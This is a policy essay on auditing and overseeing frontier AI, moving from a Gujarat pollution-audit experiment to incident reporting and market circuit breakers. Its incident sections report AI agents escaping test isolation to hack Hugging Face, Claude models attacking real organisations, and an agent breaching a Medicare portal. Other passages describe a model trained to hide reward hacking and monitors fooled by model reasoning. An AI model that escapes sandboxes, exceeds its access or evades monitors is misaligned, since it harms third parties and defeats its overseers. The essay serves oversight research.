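### The pollution experiment in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required independent audits of highly polluting plants since 1996. Auditors visit each plant three times a year, measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the state regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate.

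Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system. A random draw placed 233 of 473 plants in the new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system, which ran for two years, had four parts:

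- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the others received 40,000 or 35,000.

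Even a 20% chance of a back-check on each reading can deter repeated falsification. If an auditor falsifies 10 readings and each has an independent 20% chance of being checked, the probability that none is checked is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, many of them just below it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the effect remained when each firm's reports under one system were compared with its reports under the other. The same firms therefore reported more truthfully when their income no longer depended on pleasing the plant's owners, and the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

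About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than plants in the old one. The average difference was 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They risked the heaviest penalties if auditors reported accurately, because the regulator reserved those penalties for readings far above the limit.

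Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. They have some weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own. They also argue that the parts depend on one another: a plant could undo the effect of higher pay by bribing the auditor if nobody checked the readings, and random assignment achieves little if the fee does not cover the cost of measuring. The experiment took place in one Indian state, and the researchers warn that its results may not apply to other industries.

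The setting helped because pollution is a physical quantity that a second examiner can measure again, and because there were hundreds of plants. A second evaluator of an AI model can repeat a test on a saved copy, which is easier than finding a factory in the same condition ten days later. But no instrument can check a judgement that a company's catastrophic risk is "low". There are also few frontier developers. If six of them had an audit each year, checking 20% of the audits would mean re-examining about one company. Repeating a random share of the individual findings in every audit would be more useful.

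### What different kinds of access reveal

An independent auditor can miss much if the company decides what the auditor sees. The least a company can offer is black-box access, which lets an examiner send inputs and read outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that law should require at least this much, because it produces concrete evidence about the actual system, whatever its design, and because anyone can query an AI model many times. The paper goes too far in describing the results as "guaranteed to be faithful" to behaviour in practice, since a model may behave differently if it detects a test or if the instructions or filters around it change.

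Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe how auditors can use white-box access, which includes access to a model's weights. They can mount stronger attacks because the weights let them calculate which change of wording will bring the model closer to a forbidden answer, much as a training program calculates how to reduce errors. With black-box access, an attacker has to guess. Auditors with the weights can also train the model a little further. If a short period of extra training makes a model give dangerous instructions that it used to refuse, the model already had the ability to give them. This matters especially for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can train it further in the same way.

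Auditors can learn things from documents and staff that they cannot learn from a model's weights. Internal records may show that a company ran a test five times and published the best result, or that an engineer's warning went unanswered. Casper and colleagues include training data, code and internal evaluation findings in this kind of information, and note that it also helps auditors decide what to test.

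| Access | What an auditor can find | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | How the model responds to the auditor's own questions | Behaviour that appears only outside tests, and abilities behind refusals |
| White-box | Weaknesses that stronger attacks expose, and abilities that extra training restores | How the company trained the model and where it uses it |
| Documents and staff | Unpublished results, ignored warnings and internal uses | Anything that nobody recorded or is willing to disclose |

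*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, gives some evidence of how examiners' access affects what they find. The researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the programs that score answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then examined the model without being told of this aim. The three teams with access to the weights and training data discovered it, and the team with only black-box access did not. Four teams are a very small sample. The successful teams also searched the training data, so the result supports broad access more clearly than inspection of the weights alone.

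Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, so that people can tell a brief check from a thorough one. The lowest involves a few weeks or months of black-box testing of one system, with some internal information about it. The next takes several months and adds partial access to the model's internals, company records and interviews. At the third level, auditors stay for years, with white-box access to every model and authority to pursue any concern. The highest is continuous verification designed to detect deliberate deception. In January 2026 they judged the lowest level achievable, expected the second to be achievable by mid-year with some investment, and considered the top two not yet feasible.

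Audits at the two lower levels may catch mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. Many people believe that a financial audit guarantees honest accounts, but auditors promise much less. Accountants call this the "expectations gap". AI companies could benefit from the same misunderstanding by advertising a few weeks of tests as an independent audit. A law that requires audits should therefore specify the level of assurance as well as how often audits happen.

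Giving auditors deeper access increases the risk of theft, because more people can copy the weights. Auditors can reduce this risk by working on the company's premises and machines, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for the most sensitive information.

### Whether the law should require inspection of internals

The case for compulsory inspection is that behavioural evidence is limited. Many mechanisms could produce any finite set of good answers, and some of them would produce bad answers in other situations. A model may decline to help with a cyberattack because it lacks the ability, because a filter intervened, or because it recognised a test. The transcript may look the same in each case, but the danger in use differs. An inspector who could read Volkswagen's software might have found the defeat device without driving the car. A legal duty to open models to inspection would also give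 companies a reason to invest in better inspection tools.

Similarly, a trading model can do reasonably well on average while internally confusing two types of market. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets* that no outside observer would detect this weakness. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model from its internal activity, might reveal it.

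Their own results show why a court should be cautious. They trained a small model on about 21 years of share prices and economic data, then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that people may be able to name. In an earlier version of the study, these features identified rising, falling and sideways markets with a perfect F1 score of 1.00, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

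The researchers then removed three inputs that overlapped with the definition of the market types, switched off the part of the training that had taught the model to classify these types, and tightened other controls. The score fell to 0.398. A simple statistical formula applied to the raw data scored 0.435, and the same tool scored 0.364 on an untrained model with random weights. All five findings of the earlier version had passed the usual checks but failed the new ones.

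This was a small financial model, so the failure is weak evidence of how well the tools work on frontier models. But it shows that an examiner can create a convincing explanation by accident. Any company facing a penalty because of an internal reading would hire experts to raise this objection, and at present the objection would often be reasonable.

Results on large language models have been more encouraging, though incomplete. In 2025 Anthropic traced chains of internal features in one of its Claude models to explain how it plans a rhyme or combines two facts, and reported that the method gave a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. By November 2026 the company was using similar tools to look for signs that Mythos 5.2 recognised when it was being tested. Such tools are clearly useful for finding problems, but a legal verdict would need more, above all a known error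 rate for findings such as "this model is concealing its aim". No such error rate seems to exist for frontier models.

The law could require companies to give auditors access to a model's internals (white-box access), while basing penalties on evidence that others can reproduce. An auditor who found internal signs of deception would design a test to bring the behaviour out. If the model then deceived someone, the transcript would be good evidence. If it did not, the signs might still justify a delay or further tests, but would hardly justify a fine. White-box access is already worth requiring on this basis, since it lets auditors use stronger attacks and extra training to produce behaviour that a second examiner can confirm.

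### The Hugging Face inquiry and pressure on evaluators

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, and they published a 91-page analysis. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, when many of the key steps took place. OpenAI's own 37-page report covered what happened before and after.

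The investigators had far more than black-box access, but they lacked the time to read everything. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages. The investigators used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for much of the reading, although a version of it had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that the model had lied to them. OpenAI donated the computing credits for the work, worth about $400,000. Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the report, called it a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI.

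To their credit, the investigators were frank about these weaknesses. Still, the company under investigation chose the dates, provided the main tool and paid for the computing. A regulator could have set the dates, and a public fund could have paid for the computing. The tool would be harder to replace, because no human team could read such records quickly, and a rival's model might have a different bias.

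Personal ties are another concern. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that he joined the board after the inquiry ended, and METR says it takes no funding from frontier AI companies. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR. Some White House officials consider the existing evaluators too close to the companies, while people in the field reply that the field has always been small and that former employees know best how to test the models. Both views are probably right. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period before anyone moves between an AI company and an auditor, but a long one would shrink the small pool of experts.

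Evaluators also describe depending on AI companies' goodwill for continued access. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them (Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*, 2026). State Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan recalls evaluators telling her that they have to be careful because "we want them to let us back in", and she asks what they leave out as a result (Lost Coast Outpost, *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure*, 2026).

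These remarks show that the incentive exists, but not how often it changes a report. In Gujarat, the researchers measured the bias by sending a second team to the same plants. No one has done the equivalent for AI evaluations.

### Audit duties in Illinois, California and the European Union

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A draft of SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to address opposition, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

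In September 2026 California passed two laws about who may assess or audit AI. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to certify independent verification organisations, which can assess AI models. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a 2025 version of AB 1405 covered audits that other state laws require and let the public report misconduct by auditors. A June 2026 version would have exempted licensed accountants who met certain conditions from some of the rules on independence and reporting, according to CalMatters, a non-profit news organisation. MLex (2026) describes the two laws as groundwork for future audit requirements.

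A registry will be useful when audits become compulsory, but Gujarat's experience suggests that it will not make auditors report honestly. Gujarat already had certified auditors and could remove them for cheating, but false readings were still common because plants chose and paid their own auditors.

Proposals that California published in November 2026 come closer to dealing with this. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises them as mandatory standards with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state would license auditors and could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or technical skill. It would also consider assigning auditors to companies.

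Having the state assign auditors would reproduce one part of the Gujarat reform. AI companies would apparently still pay the auditors, since the proposals include a surcharge on those fees to fund a public computing service. Paying auditors a fixed fee through a central fund would make their income depend less on the company's satisfaction. The state would also need someone to repeat a share of the tests, because without these back-checks an assigned auditor has little reason to work hard, even with less reason to please the company.

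California legislators are now considering a more intrusive arrangement. The Assure Act, described in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026), would station outside auditors within the companies. They could see changes as they happened, which would help with models that developers update every few weeks. But auditors who spend years beside the same engineers may come to share their point of view. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot remain impartial once deeply involved in a client's interests. Regular rotation would reduce this risk, but new auditors would know the company less well.

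The European Union gives public authorities more direct powers, so their examiners do not depend on companies to invite them back. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, established in June 2026, can trigger the Commission's investigative powers by issuing an alert about a specific risk. According to TNW, a third of the panel's members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a company.

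Routine evaluation in Europe still depends mostly on the companies. Developers can sign the Act's code of practice to help show that they comply with the Act. The code asks signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose the most serious risks. It allows exceptions if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company looks for a suitable evaluator and cannot find one. The second exception is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but a company that wants to avoid scrutiny has little reason to search hard.

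### Regulatory markets and the competition to be lenient

Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire enough experts to audit frontier companies themselves, and favour private auditors under public supervision. A more ambitious version of this idea had appeared in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who advised on California's November proposals, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

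Under one proposal, the government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of a certain kind of accident. Private firms devise ways to achieve those outcomes and apply for a licence to act as regulators. Every AI company must hire a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one. The government monitors the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator whose clients miss the targets. Competition should reward regulators that find cheaper or more effective methods, and they can pay the salaries needed to attract experts. Insurers could play a similar role, since their own money is at stake.

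AI companies may choose the most lenient regulator. Credit rating agencies present a similar risk. Duflo and colleagues describe research that compared an agency paid by the companies it rates with one paid by investors. The gap between their ratings of the same companies was wider where the first agency seemed to have more business to gain. A certificate from a lenient regulator would be worth even more to an AI company if it also brought legal protection.

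Competition could in principle favour strict regulators if customers valued a demanding certificate. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a July 2026 version of SB 813 would have set minimum standards for compliance and separate "advanced safety standards", with verification organisations assessing whether a model went well beyond the minimum. A hospital or bank might pay more for a model that met the higher standard. But the people a model could harm are often not its customers, and they have no say in which certificate a developer buys.

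Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to keep standards from falling by revoking the licences of regulators that fail. This could work for frequent, countable faults, because the government would soon notice if one regulator's clients produced invented citations at three times the rate of another's. For rare catastrophes, a careless regulator and a careful one might have identical records for years. The government would then have to judge their methods instead of their results, which would require many of the experts that the market was supposed to spare it from hiring.

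## Limits on use, gradual release and incident reporting

Tests and audits happen at intervals, and a system can cause harm between them. Regulators therefore also limit what a running system may do. They can relax or tighten those limits as experience accumulates, but only if someone reports the failures.

### Caps on exposure

An exposure limit restricts how much damage a failure can do, whatever its cause. In US commodity markets, position limits cap the number of contracts that one speculator may hold, and the regulator does not need to know why the speculator is buying. As a contract approaches delivery, the cap is generally no more than a quarter of the supply available. A trader who held much more could force everyone who had promised to deliver the commodity to buy it at an inflated price.

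Other limits restrict a system to tested conditions. A medicine's label lists its approved uses, and a driverless car's permit can restrict it to certain roads, speeds and weather. How well these limits work depends on who controls the system's use. A robotaxi company can program its limits into every car, but US doctors may legally prescribe a medicine for unapproved uses. David Radley and colleagues estimated that unapproved uses made up about a fifth of office-based doctors' prescribing of common medicines in 2001.

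A limit on each unit may fail to limit the total. Suppose a company lets each of its AI agents spend up to $200 a day without approval. If 50,000 copies share the same fault, they can waste $10 million a day while each stays within its limit. US commodity regulators face a similar problem when one trader uses several accounts, so they add together accounts under common control. An AI company would need a combined cap on all copies of a model.

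### Permission in stages

Drug companies usually test a new medicine on a few dozen people, then a few hundred, then hundreds or thousands. Each stage limits how many people a dangerous drug can hurt and provides evidence for deciding on the next. Waymo expands its robotaxi service similarly, moving from closed-course trials to phased testing on public roads, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

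Each stage has to be large enough to reveal serious failures. By the rule of three, 140,000 trial conversations without a serious failure could still mean more than 2,000 such failures a day once an AI model has 100 million conversations daily. The company should also decide in advance what result would stop the expansion, because commercial pressure to continue grows with every stage.

### Vioxx and evidence gathered after approval

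The FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck had designed to cause fewer ulcers and less stomach bleeding than older drugs, in May 1999. A trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients, published in 2000, confirmed this benefit, but about 0.4% of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Because the trial had no placebo group, Merck could argue that naproxen protected the heart and that Vioxx was harmless. The FDA had no power to order a new label at the time, and it did not reach agreement with Merck on a label describing the heart risk until April 2002.

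The decisive evidence of harm came from a trial that Merck ran to find out whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon. Merck gave 2,586 people either Vioxx or a placebo. Heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events affected 46 people on Vioxx and 26 on the placebo. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 for every 100 people treated for a year. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

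Doctors' reports could hardly have settled the question. At 0.72 extra events per 100 patients a year, a doctor with 50 patients on Vioxx would have seen one extra case about every three years, and heart attacks are already common among older people. Voluntary reports are much better at revealing an unusual harm, such as sudden liver failure in young adults, than an increase in a common one. To detect such an increase, researchers need a comparison group. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to require safety studies and label changes after approval.

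AI models could cause harms of the same kind. If an update made users slightly more likely to delay seeing a doctor, no single conversation would look like an incident. Gradual release could reveal the effect with little extra effort if the company chose the first users at random and compared them with those still waiting, much as in a drug trial. The comparison ends once everyone has the update, so a regulator interested in harms that appear slowly would have to ask for a longer delay than companies usually want.

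### California's freeway ban on Waymo

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The restriction covers Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Three cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Paoletto reports that the DMV found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections and restrictions. Waymo said the Highway 101 incidents involved no collisions or injuries.

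Waymo's cars continued to serve city streets. The freeway restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The order applies only in California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted the company's freeway rides in the state.

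The DMV seems right to have acted on near misses. Waymo's low injury rate was little reason to wait, because the human figures Waymo compares it with exclude freeways. The DMV also did not have to establish why the software misread the closures, because it knew where the failures were most dangerous, and freeways are easy to define and easy for Waymo to remove from its cars' routes. The fault may still occur on city streets, which also have construction zones, but a car that enters one at 25 miles an hour is less likely to kill someone than a car that enters at 65.

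### Restricted access and limits on agents

A general-purpose AI model has no clearly separate setting, like a freeway, that can be put off limits. The same question about a software flaw may come from someone repairing it or someone planning to exploit it, so developers often limit access by user instead of by topic. OpenAI, for example, runs a trusted-access programme that gives approved security teams greater access to its models' cyber capabilities, and it added Hugging Face to the programme after the July breach.

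Such limits depend on knowing who the users are. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports.

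Agents take actions as well as answer questions, so they need limits on what they may read, change and spend. An agent that pays a company's invoices might be allowed to read invoices but not personnel files, and to pay known suppliers up to a set amount. If a supplier's bank details changed, a person would have to approve the new ones. The company should set these limits in the permissions on the agent's accounts, so that they hold even if the agent misinterprets its instructions. Human approval protects less than it appears to when there are hundreds of requests a day, because people stop reading them.

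*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes a framework for finance in which agents that deal with clients or work in hostile conditions would need human approval, while agents in low-risk, controlled settings inside the firm would have more freedom. Matching an agent's freedom to the risk is sensible, but a setting inside the firm may be less controlled than it appears.

OpenAI also used staged release for its language model GPT-2. Between February and November 2019 it released four successively larger versions, watching how people used each one before releasing the next. It could not have recalled any of them, because the weights were public and people had downloaded copies. Developers of open-weight models therefore have to take most precautions before each release.

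These limits mainly concern customers, but the most serious incidents AI companies disclosed in 2026 involved models the companies were running themselves.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped from a test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that block dangerous requests from the public (OpenAI, 2026). The main remaining barrier was the test's isolation from the internet, and the models found a previously unknown flaw in it.

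*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that around the end of May an internal OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission and using an improvised message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged the message board, but the staff on duty decided that the test did not need to stop. The agents went on to run their own programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI later conceded that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

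Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems. It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible, and OpenAI identified its own models five days later, as Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. OpenAI says its security team had also noticed the unusual activity. Both the technical barrier and the human decision behind it had failed. The second failure is more instructive for a regulator, because a monitor is of little use if the staff who receive its alerts have no clear rule for stopping a test.

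### Anthropic's four test incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 test runs, and by the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models had been set exercises in breaking into fictional targets and had been told they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the exercises. Neither company had noticed the intrusions, nor had the two victims Anthropic had reached by the time it published its account.

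The first search missed a fourth incident, which happened in January and was discovered only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records. An automated filter selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Basic limits failed here. The internet connection was left open, nobody watched the tests closely enough as they ran, and the instructions did not say which systems the models could attack. When Anthropic reran parts of one incident with added signs that the attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Mythos 5, however, kept taking harmful steps as the evidence of a real target became stronger, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Clear instructions therefore help, but they cannot replace a closed connection. Anthropic also found that the safeguards on its public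 model Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, which suggests that ordinary limits can work when a company leaves them on.

Internet access can cause problems even when testers grant it deliberately. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Mythos 5 a live connection for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions on the internet.

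### The Medicare portal breach

In the third case, an internal OpenAI agent running without the usual public safeguards was asked to research medical spending rather than to take a hacking test. On 19 June it failed to get unpublished data from one Australian agency and then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no sign that it had read patients' records.

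Documents tabled in Australia's parliament, set out in order in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), show how slowly the government learned of the breach. OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August, after a review of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, at an address meant for tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

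According to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and ordered an inquiry, which will also examine why Australia's own security agencies did not detect the breach. A limit on the agent's permissions might have prevented the breach, because a research agent's work requires reading public web pages but not running commands on someone else's server.

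### Reporting deadlines and what they cover

US states have begun to set deadlines for reporting such events. California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. In November 2026, California's expert panel proposed shortening the state's deadline to 48 hours and widening the range of incidents that companies must report, according to Lost Coast Outpost.

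The deadlines run from when the company learns of the incident, so they do nothing about the time before that. The Medicare breach shows how much this matters. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to tell Services Australia. If each deadline had applied from 12 August, the result would have been:

| Deadline | Days from discovery to report | Days from breach to report |
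|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | 29 | 83 |
| SB 53 | 15 | 69 |
| RAISE Act | 3 | 57 |
| California's 2026 proposal | 2 | 56 |

Cutting the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours would have saved 13 days, while faster detection could have saved up to 54. A short deadline still helps when an attack is under way and other organisations can protect themselves.

The definition of an incident may matter more than the reporting deadline. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the 2026 breaches, so most of them probably fell outside the law's definition. In *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) points out that the EU's rules may not cover the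 model that OpenAI mainly blames, because the company kept it for internal use.

The FRONTIER Act, a proposal in the US Congress, would extend reporting to near misses, which is a substantial improvement in principle. The agents that reached the internet in May had apparently not yet harmed anyone outside OpenAI, and a report then could have led someone to question the test weeks before the breach. Deciding which near misses to include is difficult, because agents often try forbidden actions and a regulator that received every blocked attempt would learn very little. A better threshold might be any case in which a model got past a barrier the company was relying on, whether or not harm followed.

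Early reports will contain mistakes. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. By September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it had trusted too much in what they said they believed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* records a similar change, from viewing the problem as one of security to viewing it as one of misaligned behaviour. A sensible law would therefore require a few facts within days and an explanation later. It should also require the company to tell the victim directly, since a report to an office in California would not have helped Services Australia.

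A legal duty to report does not guarantee prompt reports. An audit examined 165 data breaches that Services Australia had reported to the privacy regulator over seven years. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that the agency took 50 days or more to notify the regulator of 71% of them.

### Aviation's protected reports

Aviation has the best-known way of getting people to admit mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

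The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a voluntary reporting system. It handed the system to the space agency NASA in 1976 because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing a report. A pilot who breaks a rule and reports it within ten days normally avoids a fine or suspension, unless the violation was deliberate or involved a crime or an accident. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent in about 2 million reports.

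These reports cannot show how common a problem is, since people choose what to report. Nor can anyone say precisely how many crashes the reporting system has prevented. But it collects information that an inspector would never find, because often only the crew knows that anything went wrong.

Parts of aviation's reporting system would transfer well to AI. Reports should go to a body that does not impose penalties, and a company that promptly reports an accidental near miss should face a lighter penalty than one that hides it. Disclosure now brings legal trouble. After OpenAI published its account, Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena and California later sued it over the Hugging Face breach. Australia's inquiry is considering criminal charges. These responses may well be justified, and aviation's rules would not have protected an actual accident either. But such responses give the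 next company a reason to disclose less, so the law needs to separate near misses clearly from harm to others and limit protection to near misses.

Anonymity is harder to copy because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, and a description of an incident may identify the company at once. Protection for individual employees is more realistic. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) lists whistleblower protection among the law's main provisions, and the November proposals would extend it to contractors and former employees. Such protection matters because the engineers who see a warning are often not the managers who decide whether to report it.

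### Whether companies can detect what they must report

A pilot usually knows when a near miss has happened, but an AI company may not. Anthropic's fourth incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and the first deliberate search for such cases missed it. Victims can't be relied on to notice incidents either, since Hugging Face caught its intruder but Services Australia did not.

Automated monitors help, but the system they watch can mislead them. Anthropic found that one type, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the target as simulated. Anthropic's monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the same behaviour. Anthropic ran these tests itself, on incidents it already knew about, so they are weaker evidence of how well the monitors would catch new kinds of failure.

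A reporting law should therefore require companies to look for incidents. Companies could keep records of every connection between an agent and an outside system, including during internal tests, and outside examiners could search a random sample. Examiners could also plant harmless staged escapes among a company's test runs and count how many the company finds. If it found 40 out of 50, a regulator could infer that it misses about one in five escapes of that type, and could restrict its riskiest tests until its detection rate improved.

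## How automatic halts work in financial markets

Stock exchanges decide in advance what will stop trading. When prices fall by a set percentage, trading stops automatically, whatever the cause. Traders call this trading halt a circuit breaker. In June 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's staff had to judge for themselves whether a warning about the company's agents was serious enough to stop a test, and they let the test run.

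### From the 1987 crash to the present rule

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 22.6%. Parts of the market broke down under the selling. The presidential task force on the crash, led by Nicholas Brady, called these breakdowns "ad hoc circuit breakers" and argued that planned halts coordinated between markets would be far better. US exchanges adopted the first such halts in 1988.

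US exchanges have had trouble choosing the thresholds for market-wide halts since 1988, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by US exchanges and trading firms. The 1988 rule stopped trading for an hour after the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours after it fell 400. At the time these were falls of 12% and 19%, but as the index rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, but the index kept rising, and when a halt was first triggered, on 27 October 1997, 350 points was a fall of only 4.54%. Trading resumed after half an hour, the Dow lost another 200 points, and the second halt closed the market for the day. Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later found little evidence that the market had been short of buyers. In 1998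 the exchanges switched to percentage thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%.

The current rule dates from 2012. It uses the S&P 500, a broader index of large US companies, and measures the fall from the previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 pm | From 3:25 pm |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | All US share trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes | Trading continues |
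| 20% | The market closes for the day | The market closes for the day |

The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day.

A single share can collapse while the index hardly moves, so each share also has its own price band, and exchanges may not execute trades outside it. The band is generally 5% above and below the share's average price over the previous five minutes for large companies, and 10% for most others, according to *Circuit Breakers Explained* on Pro Trader Dashboard, a website for traders. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

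### What a pause is for

A share price may fall because the company is worth less, or because many people want to sell at once and there are few buyers. A halt cannot help in the first case, but it does little harm, since the price still falls when trading resumes. In the second case, it gives buyers time to arrive. An exchange can therefore impose a short halt without knowing which case applies.

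Halts also interrupt chains of automatic selling. Many investors place "stop orders", which are instructions to a broker to sell automatically if the price drops to a certain level. One investor's sale at $95 may push the price to $94, which triggers another investor's order. During a halt, people can still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place, so the chain stops. The exchange then restarts trading with an auction, which matches waiting orders at the single price that allows the most shares to trade. Suppose investors want to sell 10,000 shares but buyers near the current price want only 1,000. Without a pause, the remaining 9,000 would sell at lower and lower prices. If enough buyers appear during the pause, the auction can sell all 10,000 at one price.

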